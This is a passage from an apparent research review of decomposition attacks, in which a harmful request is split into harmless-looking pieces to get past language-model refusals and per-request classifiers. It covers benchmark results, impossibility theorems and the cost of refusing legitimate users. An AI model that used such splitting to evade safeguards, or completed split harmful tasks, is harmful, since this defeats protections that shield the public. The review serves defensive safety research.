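| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

Splitting the questions helped most clearly with GPT-5, raising its score by 49 points over direct asking, far more than any jailbreak did. But a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses everything scores below someone who guesses. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, which is close to the weak model's score. The uplift as the researchers define it is therefore about 25 points, roughly half the gain over direct asking.

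The experiment provides less evidence about decomposition for the models at the bottom of the table. They answered most of the questions when asked directly, so an attacker had little reason to split the questions up. Differences of a few points between methods also mean little with only 50 questions. The experiment treats the answers that strong models agree on as correct, so some of those answers may be wrong.

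Brown and colleagues also tested whether splitting a question makes it easier to answer. When they split ordinary questions that the strong model was willing to answer, accuracy was lower than when they asked the model directly. Splitting therefore helps an attacker only when the strong model would otherwise refuse.

The models also refused about half the pieces as unacceptable. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, but those answers were enough to raise the score. The newer version of decomposition, which did better on every model except o3-mini, used a splitting model trained only on harmless questions. Refusal training is unlikely to keep this skill from attackers, since breaking a problem into smaller ones is a normal part of reasoning.

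### Agents that carry out the pieces

Multiple-choice questions test whether an attacker can learn a fact. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work, can also take harmful actions themselves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, which tests this with 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company that has databases, file storage and a messaging system. The tasks include falsifying records, financial crime and data theft.

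The researchers chose tasks that need several dependent steps, and a language model split each one into three to nine pieces, six on average. To check that the pieces looked harmless, the researchers gave all 1,522 to three guard models that had played no part in creating them. Each guard classified every piece without the original task or the other pieces. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the pieces benign. One person checked 150 of the pieces and agreed with each guard at least 94% of the time.

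A small share of suspicious pieces can still affect many tasks. If a guard flags 3% of pieces at random and each task has six, about 17% of tasks will contain at least one flagged piece. The check would also be stronger if the researchers had reported how the guards judged the whole tasks, because a guard that rarely recognizes harmful instructions to agents would call most pieces benign even if they were harmful.

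Some pieces also looked harmless only because the splitting model had hidden their harmful content. These are closer to nested requests, and an agent could have found the problem by examining the material it was handling. DecompBench therefore measures a mixture of decomposition and disguise, and better training may stop some of its attacks.

The researchers gave seven agents each task as a whole and then in pieces. They cleared the conversation after every piece, so only the state of the simulated company's systems carried over. The table gives percentages of tasks. An agent counts as refusing a split task if it refuses any piece, and as completing a task only if it meets every condition for success.

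| Agent | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven agents refused about nine in ten tasks when given them whole, but no more than one in six when the tasks were split into harmless requests. They completed between 43% and 68% of the split tasks and almost none of the whole ones. A weak Llama model without refusal training neither refused nor completed any tasks, so the tasks required a capable agent.

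Fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%. If it had attempted the refused tasks and succeeded as often as it did on the others, it would have completed about 21%. It completed 32% of the split tasks. Much of the gain probably came from having the steps laid out, since the whole tasks described only the intended result. Splitting seems to make long computer tasks easier, although it made answers to ordinary questions worse.

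The two newest models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused split tasks more often and completed fewer of them than the smaller models from the same developers. Most of their failures were still errors in execution, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. But the researchers count any failure without an explicit refusal as a failure of capability. That category would include an agent that hesitated over a suspicious piece and left it unfinished, so the figures may understate how often caution stopped an attack.

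### How many tasks can be split

DecompBench contains only tasks designed for splitting, and BSD contains only questions that strong models refuse and weak ones get wrong, so neither can show what share of harmful tasks an attacker could split.

The largest direct estimate comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who used one model to split 40,000 WildJailbreak objectives and another to judge whether the pieces kept the original meaning. The second model judged that they did for 38.8% of the objectives. A task could fail this test because the first model split it poorly, where a better one would have succeeded. It could also pass although some pieces were plainly harmful, or although nobody could combine the answers into anything that worked. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

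The figure also depends on what WildJailbreak contains. A long technical project can be split into many useful parts, unlike a request for one insulting sentence. If the most dangerous tasks tend to be long projects, splitting may work on a larger share of them than of harmful requests in general.

Producing a plausible plan is easier than carrying it out. Sun and colleagues used a model with its refusals removed to split 491 artificial programming tasks that two commercial models had refused. The model produced a plan in the correct format for every task. The researchers then sent each piece to the protected service once, tested every answer, and tested the combined program. The combined program passed for 262 tasks (53%). The rest failed because some of the code did not work or did not fit together. An attacker who could revise the plan and ask again would probably do better. But the researchers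 had written each task with two to six separate outputs, so these tasks were easier to divide than most.

Kothamasu and colleagues also tested three agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 harmful agent tasks that were not designed to split naturally. Splitting the tasks raised the success rate from 32.6% to 48.5% for GPT-5-mini, from 31.8% to 44.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 29.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. The agents refused between 7% and 24% of the split tasks, compared with 2% to 6% on DecompBench. Splitting still worked on these less suitable tasks, but more of the pieces were recognizably harmful. The two stronger agents improved by far less than the 68 points they gained on DecompBench, partly because they already completed about a third of the MT-AgentRisk tasks without splitting.

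*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also reports suspicious pieces, based on a check of 300 splits of 100 harmful requests. The splits were meant to keep any one piece from stating the whole request, but some pieces still partly indicated a harmful purpose.

In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model split 600 harmful aims from 12 subject areas into five neutrally worded questions each, then sent every question to eight models in separate conversations. On average, the models refused 3.2% of the questions outright, partly refused 7.2% and answered the rest in full. GPT-5.2 rarely refused outright but partly refused 19.2%. If its full and partial refusals were spread randomly across the questions, it would have answered all five in full for only about 31% of the aims. The share would be higher if refusals cluster on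 the more dangerous aims, as they probably do.

A partial refusal may still help an attacker. Liao and colleagues had another model combine the five answers from each system, then used four judge models to compare how useful the combinations were for the original aim. Despite GPT-5.2's partial refusals, the combinations built from its answers were competitive with those from other models. DeepSeek's were less useful, perhaps because it refused 11% of the questions outright, which left less to combine.

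### What a more capable model contributes

The strong model contributes ordinary competent help, so one would expect better models to contribute more. Jones and colleagues report this pattern, but their programming results support it only weakly. Llama 2 70B succeeded 39.0% of the time with the least capable Claude 3 model and 42.7% with the most capable, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liao and colleagues kept the questions, the combining model and the judges fixed, and found that larger Qwen and Gemma models gave more useful answers than smaller ones from the same family. These results support a ranking of the models but don't measure total harm, because the combining model was also given the harmful aim and might have written something useful without the answers.

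They also prove a bound on the effect. Let $R_n$ be the probability that combining a model's answers to $k$ permitted questions gives a forbidden result, and let $R^*$ be the same probability if the answers came from the ideal distribution that the model's training approximates. Let $\Delta_n$ be the model's excess loss, which measures how far its answers are from that ideal on average. Then

$$|R_n - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta_n}{2}}.$$

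As the model gets better at answering permitted questions, the risk from combining its answers approaches $R^*$. If the ingredients of something harmful are scattered across the training data, $R^*$ may be high even if no single document contains them all. The proof does not show that every improvement raises the risk.

In practice the bound is very loose. With five questions, it allows any probability from 0 to 1 once the excess loss reaches 0.4 per answer, in natural-logarithm units. For a 60-token answer, that is less than 0.007 per token. The result explains why training a model to answer harmless questions well could add to composed harm, but not how much it would add.

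### Reported cases

Accounts of real misuse describe people carrying out harmful projects through many smaller requests. Kothamasu and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attackers divided a complex cyberattack into phases and smaller tasks, which they ran over many interactions.

Brown and colleagues give an example in which the individual requests were more ordinary. According to a 2025 threat report by Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI, people committed fraud by applying for jobs under false identities, and used language models at each step of the recruitment process. Their requests included drafting cover letters and answering interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for.

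Brown and colleagues also discuss the explosion of a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, in which one person died and seven were injured. Police said the perpetrator had used ChatGPT, and news reports described several separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Those reports do not show that the answers gave him anything he could not have found with an ordinary search, so the case is weak evidence of uplift.

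People also work through large projects in steps when they have nothing to hide. The job applicants may have asked for one document at a time because that is how recruitment works, not because they expected a model to refuse the whole scheme. The motive makes no difference to a service that sees one request at a time, but it matters for judging how often attackers split tasks because refusal training has blocked the direct request.

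Nobody has published a good estimate of how common these attacks are. Liao and colleagues note that making one would require private usage logs, which they did not have. Even with the logs, investigators would have to work out which harmless-looking requests belonged together, and some of the answers might have come from another company's model.

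## Whether a single request can reveal composed harm

Suppose a service receives the same piece 100,000 times, word for word. Twenty of those requests come from people who will misuse the combined answers, and the other 99,980 come from people with ordinary reasons for asking. A classifier that reads only the piece can learn that 0.02% of these requests lead to misuse, but it cannot identify which ones because all 100,000 are identical.

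More labels would make the classifier's estimate of the rate more precise, but the classifier would still have no way to pick out the 20. If investigators could label all 100,000 requests correctly, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.0045 percentage points. With 10 million labelled requests, the standard error would fall to about 0.00045 points.

If the classifier refuses each request at random with probability $q$, it stops a share $q$ of the misuse and refuses the same share of legitimate requests. Refusing one request in ten would stop, on average, 2 of the 20 misuse requests and 9,998 legitimate ones. In the earlier notation, $\eta(x) = 0.0002$, so the lowest possible error rate is 0.02%. The classifier reaches that rate by answering every request, so it is 99.98% accurate but catches no misuse.

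In practice, people word their requests differently, and the differences may carry information. Let $P_{\text{att}}$ and $P_{\text{leg}}$ be the distributions of wording that attackers and legitimate users choose when they ask for the same help. For the best possible classifier $f$, the gap between the share of attack pieces it refuses and the share of legitimate requests it refuses is

$$\max_f \big[\Pr(\text{refuse} \mid \text{attack}) - \Pr(\text{refuse} \mid \text{legitimate})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P_{\text{att}}(x) - P_{\text{leg}}(x)\big|.$$

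If attackers word their pieces exactly as other people do, the right-hand side is zero and no classifier can beat random refusal.

Reading the model's answer as well would not help in that case. The answer to a nested request may spell out what the user hid, but the answer to a piece is ordinary help, which the model produces from the same text whoever is asking. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that nothing a service computes from the requests it receives, including draft answers, the model's internal activity and other classifiers' scores, can show whether somebody will combine the answers elsewhere. A more capable judge would have the same problem, because the harm depends on what the person does afterwards.

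### What the impossibility theorem proves

La Malfa and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about conversations in which the defender sees only the newest message. They call a piece $x$ ambiguous if it can arrive at the same turn of a benign conversation and a malicious one. In the benign conversation, answering $x$ is useful and refusing it makes the whole conversation worthless. No answer to $x$ is harmful by itself, but in the malicious conversation answering it completes the harm and refusing prevents it.

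The theorem is that if such a piece exists, no defender without history can guarantee both zero failures and some helpfulness to the benign user. To prove this, let $p$ be the probability that the defender gives a real answer to $x$. The defender sees only $x$, so $p$ is the same in both conversations. An attacker can send the messages of the malicious conversation in order, whatever the replies, so $x$ is certain to arrive and the attack succeeds with probability at least $p$. Zero failures therefore require $p = 0$, but then the defender also refuses the benign user every time, so its helpfulness is zero.

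A service that tolerates some failures is not much better off by this standard. If helpfulness $B$ lies between 0 and 1 and is zero after a refusal, the two halves of the proof combine into

$$\mathbb{E}[B] \;\le\; p \;\le\; \max_{\text{attackers}} \Pr[\text{Fail}].$$

A defender that fails at most 5% of the time against the worst attacker can offer the benign user at most 5% of full helpfulness.

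One part of the definition is stronger than it looks. Answering $x$ must complete the harm however the model responded to the earlier messages, even if it refused every one of them. That describes an attacker who already has the other answers, perhaps from another model. It does not describe one who needs every piece from the same service. If that attacker needs $k$ pieces and the defender answers piece $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability

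$$p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k.$$

The defender can prevent an attacker from getting every piece by always refusing one and answering the rest. Legitimate users who need the refused piece still lose out, so safety and helpfulness still conflict, but the defender can choose the piece that the fewest people need.

The proof never uses the condition that $x$ is harmless by itself. That condition only makes the result apply to composed harm. Two other papers study composed harm without the legitimate user. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together if the goal requires several capabilities at once. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) assumes monitors that can tell perfectly whether a requested program is dangerous, which Rice's theorem rules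 out in general. Even with these monitors, two agents can build a dangerous program from safe ones, because each monitor correctly approves the request it receives.

These results show that judging each piece by its own harm is not enough. A monitor could still refuse harmless pieces as a precaution, but only the theorem by La Malfa and colleagues accounts for the people this would affect.

### From mosaic prompts to leaked information

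The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Glukhov and colleagues described what they called mosaic prompts, in the same paper as their proof about answers in code. They write a forbidden text $w$ as a set of permitted expressions $e_i$ put together according to a structure $S$:

$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}).$$

A user can ask for each expression in a new conversation, so the filter never sees the other expressions or the structure that combines them. Isaac Asimov's fiction contains a similar idea: robots that may not harm people each do something that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

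Stricter rules about which expressions are permitted cannot remove the problem entirely, since any text breaks down into letters and a useful model has to be able to write letters. But the attack is limited, because a user would have to know a forbidden text already to assemble it from letters. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to know how the parts fit together and which permitted requests will supply them, and that the practical risk depends on the case.

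A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure what the attacker learns. Safety tests usually ask whether an answer is permitted. They ask instead how much closer it brings somebody to forbidden knowledge. If an attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question probability $p_0$ before talking to the model and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

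$$p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

Using natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as about 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but only the first leaves the attacker fairly sure of the answer.

The measure was tested on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. The same filter screened every request to the protected model and every answer from it. Two small models served as attackers, either splitting each question into pieces or using an automated jailbreak. In biology, average leakage by this measure was 0.95 and 0.59 for the two attackers when they split the questions, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 when they used the jailbreak. In chemistry, it was 0.48 and 0.38 with splitting and 0.32 and 0.16 with the jailbreak, though one of those two differences could easily be due to chance.

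An attack usually took six exchanges. On average, the filter raised between 0.03 and 0.34 flags per attack when the attacker split the question, and between 0.13 and 2.07 when it used the jailbreak, depending on the attacker and subject. Most of the pieces therefore went unflagged.

The leakage measure also leads to a limit on defences that cannot link one conversation to another. If each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$, then $k$ answers leak at most $k\varepsilon$, plus a term for any dependence between them. A service that wants to keep the total low must therefore keep each answer's share very low. Glukhov and colleagues propose doing this by returning the real answer only some of the time, with probability

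$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\ell_{\max}},\, 1\right),$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the most that any single answer could leak to any attacker.

Suppose that $\ell_{\max}$ is 1 and the service wants to leak no more than 0.5 over ten independent answers. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the service may answer only 5% of the time, which also reduces its usefulness to 5% for everyone who asks questions of this kind. More generally, under any mechanism that limits leakage in this way, legitimate users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what an attacker wants to know, or if the answers make attackers more confident in harmless conclusions.

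The same problem came up earlier in data privacy. People who published datasets removed names and other identifiers, but others could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Researchers responded with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a published result. This approach is harder to apply to language models, because a service would have to estimate $\ell_{\max}$, the most that the best-prepared attacker could learn about each forbidden subject from any one answer.

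### Whether better classifiers of subtasks would help

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues go further in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They claim to prove that no better classifier of individual subtasks can close the gap. They study company systems in which one model receives an employee's request, plans several subtasks and hands them to other agents. Classifiers check each subtask separately, so the plan as a whole may break company policy even if every subtask passes.

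For a plan with subtasks $T_i$ and classifiers $c$ that give scores $f_c(T_i)$, they define a fragmentation score:

$$\text{FS} = 1 - \max_i \max_c f_c(T_i).$$

They count a plan as an attack only if its fragmentation score is 1, meaning that every classifier gave every subtask a score of zero, and the plan meets several other conditions, including a judge's verdict that it is unsafe. From this they conclude that no upgrade to the classifiers would help. But an upgraded classifier might give one of the subtasks a higher score. That would bring the fragmentation score below 1, and the plan would no longer count as an attack. Their theorem follows from the definition, so it does not limit what a better classifier could do.

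Their experiment suggests that a better classifier might help. They tested 14 scenarios with three subtasks each, and the two classifiers used for the fragmentation score flagged none of the 42 subtasks. But a general-purpose language model that examined the plans step by step found a violation within a single step in all 14. When the same model scored subtasks one at a time on a five-point scale, 12 scenarios had at least one subtask that scored 4, the level at which the researchers treat a whole plan as a violation. They conclude that the gap is between recognizing surface wording and reasoning about meaning, which a more capable classifier could narrow.

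That model also wrongly flagged 36% of plans that the researchers had rewritten to comply with the policy. They do not report how often it would flag single steps of compliant plans, so it is unclear whether such a classifier would be usable.

They also report that checking whole plans, with the help of rules that track where data goes, caught all 10 confirmed attacks and flagged none of eight benign plans. However, a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the plan-level judge had already called it unsafe, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive.

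The definitions in this paper do not require that a legitimate user need the same subtask. Without that requirement, a classifier may fail only because it is weak, and a better one could succeed. To test the argument that a single request cannot reveal composed harm, researchers need legitimate requests for exactly the same help that an attacker seeks in each subtask.

### A test with matched requests

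Sun and colleagues built a collection of matched benign requests. These are legitimate requests for the same help as the pieces of a harmful programming task, but nobody combines them into anything harmful. For each piece, the researchers had language models write requests for the same function in benign settings, varying the language, organization and style. They kept a request only if the protected model's answer passed the same software tests as an answer to the original piece.

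The researchers then tested eight scores from different defences on 81 attack pieces, 2,491 matched benign requests and 720,000 ordinary requests. They measured each score's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen example of one kind above a randomly chosen example of the other. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The second column of figures shows how well the scores separated attack pieces from matched benign requests, and the third shows the same comparison after the researchers removed an accidental clue.

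| Score | What it reads | Same help vs ordinary requests | Attack vs matched | Attack vs matched, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | Current request | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.489 |
| Granite Guardian | Current request | 0.723 | 0.659 | 0.499 |
| TwinGate | Request and similar earlier ones | 0.782 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Cluster judge | Groups of similar requests | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.502 |
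| Cumulative judge | Request and a summary of related ones | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.533 |
| Direct judge | Request, earlier ones and a list of harmful tasks | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.519 |
| Ledger judge | Neutral records of what requests seek | 0.989 | 0.435 | 0.542 |
| Prototype matcher | Request and stored examples of pieces | Not reported | 0.9999 | 0.512 |

Five of the eight scores worked very well for identifying what help a request sought. Six also appeared to separate attack pieces from matched benign requests, some almost perfectly, but every matched benign request began with the same 162 characters, which appeared in none of the attack pieces. The four judges read only the first 400 characters of each request, so they never reached the actual question in nearly all the matched requests.

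After the researchers deleted the shared background text, all eight scores were close to chance, between 0.489 and 0.542. TwinGate had already been close to chance because its test used text without the clue, and the ledger judge had never done better than chance. The cluster judge, at 0.502, barely distinguished between requests, giving 2,529 of 2,533 the same score.

The first row is the most informative about per-request classifiers. The word-pattern classifier read only the current request and recognized the help being requested, but could not tell who would misuse it. Granite Guardian also read only the current request, but its failure is weaker evidence because it was much worse at recognizing the help. The other six had access to earlier requests or stored records and still did no better than guessing.

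The test doesn't prove that the two kinds of request are indistinguishable. Sun and colleagues reused the same scores after deleting the clue, without training a new classifier on the shortened text, and such a classifier might have found other differences. The judges were also based on a model with only 2 billion parameters. Language models wrote the matched requests, so the test doesn't show how closely real attackers' pieces resemble real customers' requests.

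Sun and colleagues did find a difference in wording in another measurement. On three of the scores, variants written by the attacker's own model ranked as less suspicious than variants written by the service's model (AUROC 0.27 to 0.33). A defender who knew this could reverse the scores and get a useful clue. But the clue would identify the model that wrote the request, and an attacker could remove it by using a different model. In their main experiments, they rule out such clues by giving each matching request an equal share of turns in the attacker's role. This design assumes that wording reveals nothing, so those experiments cannot test whether that is true.

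### When wording gives the purpose away

If attackers do word their requests differently, a classifier can do better than random refusal. Suppose that 10 of the 20 people who will misuse the piece include some telltale phrase, and so do 1,000 of the 99,980 others. The phrase is then 50 times as common among attackers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misuse given the phrase are

$$\frac{20}{99{,}980} \times \frac{10/20}{1{,}000/99{,}980} = \frac{10}{1{,}000}.$$

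Refusing every request that contains the phrase would stop half the misuse and turn away only 1% of legitimate users. This is a real gain, even though about 99% of the people refused would be innocent, but it would last only until attackers learned to leave the phrase out.

Tests may overstate how often such clues will be available. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that public safety datasets use alarming words far more often than real attackers would. Its method rewrites harmful requests in neutral language, keeping the intent and details, to check whether models respond to the danger or only to the words. A classifier trained on the original datasets could score well by learning vocabulary that a careful attacker would never use.

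A filter can also have a good detection rate while wrongly refusing many legitimate requests. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) accepts that identical text cannot reveal different intentions. Yet a filter that was designed with knowledge of the attack and read only the request blocked many of the paper's test cases. It may have detected a real difference in wording or refused a whole class of questions. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate requests it blocked, so it is unclear which happened.

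Experts face the same difficulty. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts sorted requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk groups, keeping only those they all agreed on. They discussed the borderline cases, because the right label often depended on authorization or operational details that were missing from the request. The final set contains 50 requests of each kind by design, so it does not show how common ambiguous requests are. It does show that experts can agree that a request is ambiguous. Such a request does not contain enough information for a classifier to confidently label it harmful or harmless.

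Some pieces in the published experiments are unambiguous. In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 refused about half the pieces it received. A classifier can catch attackers who split a task carelessly, or whose task cannot be divided without leaving one suspicious part. The impossibility argument applies to the pieces that are still ambiguous.

### Pieces that few other people need

Even if wording reveals nothing, the argument also depends on many legitimate users needing the same help. If 20 attackers and only 30 other people send a particular piece, the rate of misuse is 40% instead of 0.02%. The classifier still cannot tell the two groups apart, but refusing all 50 requests now denies answers to only 30 legitimate users. A classifier can learn from labelled data how often a kind of request leads to misuse, without identifying which individuals are responsible.

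*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests partly by how often legitimate users would be expected to make them. It also considers the risk of attack, the benefit to defenders and technical complexity, among other properties. If two requests differ only in how often legitimate users would be expected to make them, a policy may answer the common one and refuse the rare one.

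If a harmful task is split into six requests and five of them are everyday questions, refusing the sixth is enough to stop an attacker who has no other source for the answer. But the attacker may split the task differently, or get the missing answer from a search engine or a weaker model. Refusing unusual requests therefore works best when the task has an unavoidable step that few people need for anything else.

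*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) examined what people ask language models about security and privacy. About a third of the prompts sought general knowledge, and others asked for help with defence or attack. The same model might polish a scammer's email for one user and draft a reply to waste a scammer's time for another. So legitimate and malicious users want similar kinds of help, but it is hard to say how often their needs overlap, because the study did not count how many people need the particular pieces of any harmful task.

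### How much failure to accept

La Malfa and colleagues require safety against every malicious aim, including the rarest. They note that one could instead average over aims, using an assumption about how common each one is. By that standard, the service in the opening example could answer all 100,000 requests and cause harm through only 0.02% of them. This might be a sensible policy if each misuse did little damage, and the impossibility theorem would then not matter much. But a rate of 0.02% would not be reassuring if one success could kill many people.

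An average is also only as reliable as the assumed rate. The figure of 20 in 100,000 is invented, and Liao and colleagues could not establish how common these attacks are in real use. The rate also would not stay fixed, since attackers may switch to whichever pieces a service is known to answer.

A system can change the answer it gives to all users even if its classifier cannot tell which of them are malicious. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* suggests bounded explanations, which answer an ambiguous question without giving actionable details. This reduces leakage by limiting how much each answer can contribute to a forbidden result. The approach suits requests where the dangerous details are recognizable and most people don't need them. When an attacker chooses a piece well, the details they need are ordinary ones, so leaving them out also gives the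 99,980 other users a worse answer.

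## What it costs to refuse the pieces

A developer could respond to the impossibility theorem by labeling the pieces themselves as requests to refuse, whoever sends them. Refusal training could learn that rule because it doesn't depend on who is asking. In the test with matched requests, a simple word-pattern classifier identified almost perfectly what help a request sought and failed only at identifying who would misuse it.

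La Malfa and colleagues prove that a service that sees only the current request cannot both avoid all failures and help the benign user who needs an ambiguous piece. They judge helpfulness by the worst-off benign user, so a policy that turns away one person can score the same as one that turns away a million. Those policies are very different to a developer, because what matters in practice is how many legitimate users lose help for each harmful task the service blocks.

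### The cheapest indispensable piece

A service can stop a task by refusing any one piece the task requires, so it should refuse the piece that the fewest other people need. If Ana needs all three answers, the neighbour can protect the surprise by not telling her about his folding chairs, which hardly anyone else asks about. If the baker refused to answer instead, he would inconvenience every customer who wanted to order a cake.

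Sun and colleagues turn this idea into a formula. Let $n_i$ be the number of legitimate requests for the same help as piece $i$. The cost of blocking the task is then

$$d = \min_i n_i,$$

where the minimum covers only the indispensable pieces. If 50,000, 8,000 and 50 legitimate users want the three pieces of a task, blocking it costs 50 refusals. If the attacker finds a way to manage without the third piece, the cost jumps to 8,000. When several different sets of pieces would complete the task, the service has to refuse at least one piece from each set.

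Protecting many tasks at once costs more. Let $D$ be the sum of the costs $d$ over all tasks, and let $B$ be the number of legitimate requests that the service is willing to refuse on average. Suppose that the service cannot tell attackers' requests from legitimate ones, that no piece belongs to two tasks, and that an attacker gets one try at each piece. The lowest attack success rate that the service can guarantee for every task is

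$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

If blocking one task requires refusing 50 legitimate requests and blocking another requires refusing 50,000, then halving the success rate of both requires refusing 25,025. A service that cared only about the average success rate over the two tasks could get the same average with 50 refusals, by blocking the first task completely and ignoring the second.

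Sun and colleagues applied this to their 91 programming tasks, which have 11,393 matched benign requests. Blocking every task would refuse 17.5% of those requests, and blocking only the quarter of tasks that affect the fewest requests would refuse 2.2%. They treat 1% as the most that a usable service could refuse. Since every task has at least ten matched requests, a service could block at most 11 of the 91 tasks within that limit.

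These percentages illustrate the calculation but don't measure how much help real customers would lose. Each piece has between 10 and 53 matched requests because of how the researchers built the collection, not because of customer demand. In real traffic, demand for different pieces could vary by a factor of thousands. If so, a developer could block some tasks with very little effect on customers, but blocking others would deny help to too many of them to be practical.

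### Fifty users or fifty thousand

Whether a cost is worth paying depends on the harm it prevents. Let $r$ be the number of legitimate users who want a piece for each person who would misuse it, and $c$ the average cost of a refusal to a legitimate user. Let $H$ be the damage from one completed misuse, and $p$ the chance that refusing the piece really prevents it. Refusal does more good than harm if

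$$pH > rc.$$

Suppose a refusal wastes $20 worth of a legitimate user's time, and only one in ten refused attackers is unable to get the answer elsewhere.

| Legitimate users per misuser | Cost per misuser refused | Cost per misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 dollars | 10,000 dollars |
| 50,000 | 1 million dollars | 10 million dollars |

Even 10 million dollars is a low price for preventing misuse that could kill thousands of people. But if the misuse would produce a program that does 5,000 dollars in damage, refusing costs more than it saves, even at a ratio of 50 to one.

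Broad refusal can therefore make sense in a narrow and very dangerous field. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, the possible damage is enormous, and the help may be hard to get elsewhere. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that Anthropic found in tests that its Fable 5 model could give a would-be bioweapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Broad refusal usually doesn't make sense in ordinary programming. Huge numbers of people want code that reads a file or sends a message, and a service that refused to write it would be useless to programmers. Most misuse of such code does limited damage, and plenty of other models can write it.

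However, the 20-dollar figure may be far too low for some users. A refusal that delays medical research could also lead to deaths, so even in a dangerous field, a developer has reason to refuse only a narrow range of requests.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how much a developer can sometimes reduce the burden of safeguards on ordinary users. At launch, the safeguards sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. This disrupts a user's work less than a flat refusal, but The Next Web reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind its classifiers with advice from experts and retrained the classifiers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that this cut the number of biology questions sent to the older model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

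The questions that now get through are mostly about everyday health and education, so imprecise rules probably caused many of the original refusals. Better rules and training can prevent refusals of that kind. But as of August 2026, Fable 5 still did not answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same request can help with research or with building a weapon. Until Anthropic gives vetted researchers access, as it plans to, the remaining refusals will mostly affect professional biologists.

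### What an average over all traffic hides

Developers usually report refusals as a share of all traffic, which makes it hard to see when one profession is refused more often. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers that guarded against chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Sharma and colleagues also tested it on 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic.

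The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, which are far more technical. Sharma and colleagues expect the error rate to fall, because larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes while blocking the same share of attacks. A better classifier would help chemists whose questions only look dangerous, but not those who need the help that the developer has decided to refuse.

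Wider coverage may also increase false positives. A version built with the same methods, but with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In a shadow deployment, a system normally records its decisions without acting on them. They compare this rate with the earlier 0.38%, but that figure came from different traffic and a different set of rules. In their own comparison of systems, the older design had a rate of 0.073%, so the reduction due to the new design is closer to a third than to seven-eighths. The exchange classifier alone had an even lower refusal rate, 0.038%.

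Even 0.05% could hide a complete loss of service for some people. Let $\pi$ be the share of benign requests that seek restricted help, $m$ the share of those that the service refuses, and $b$ the share of other benign requests that it refuses. Sun and colleagues write the overall rate as

$$\pi m + (1-\pi)b.$$

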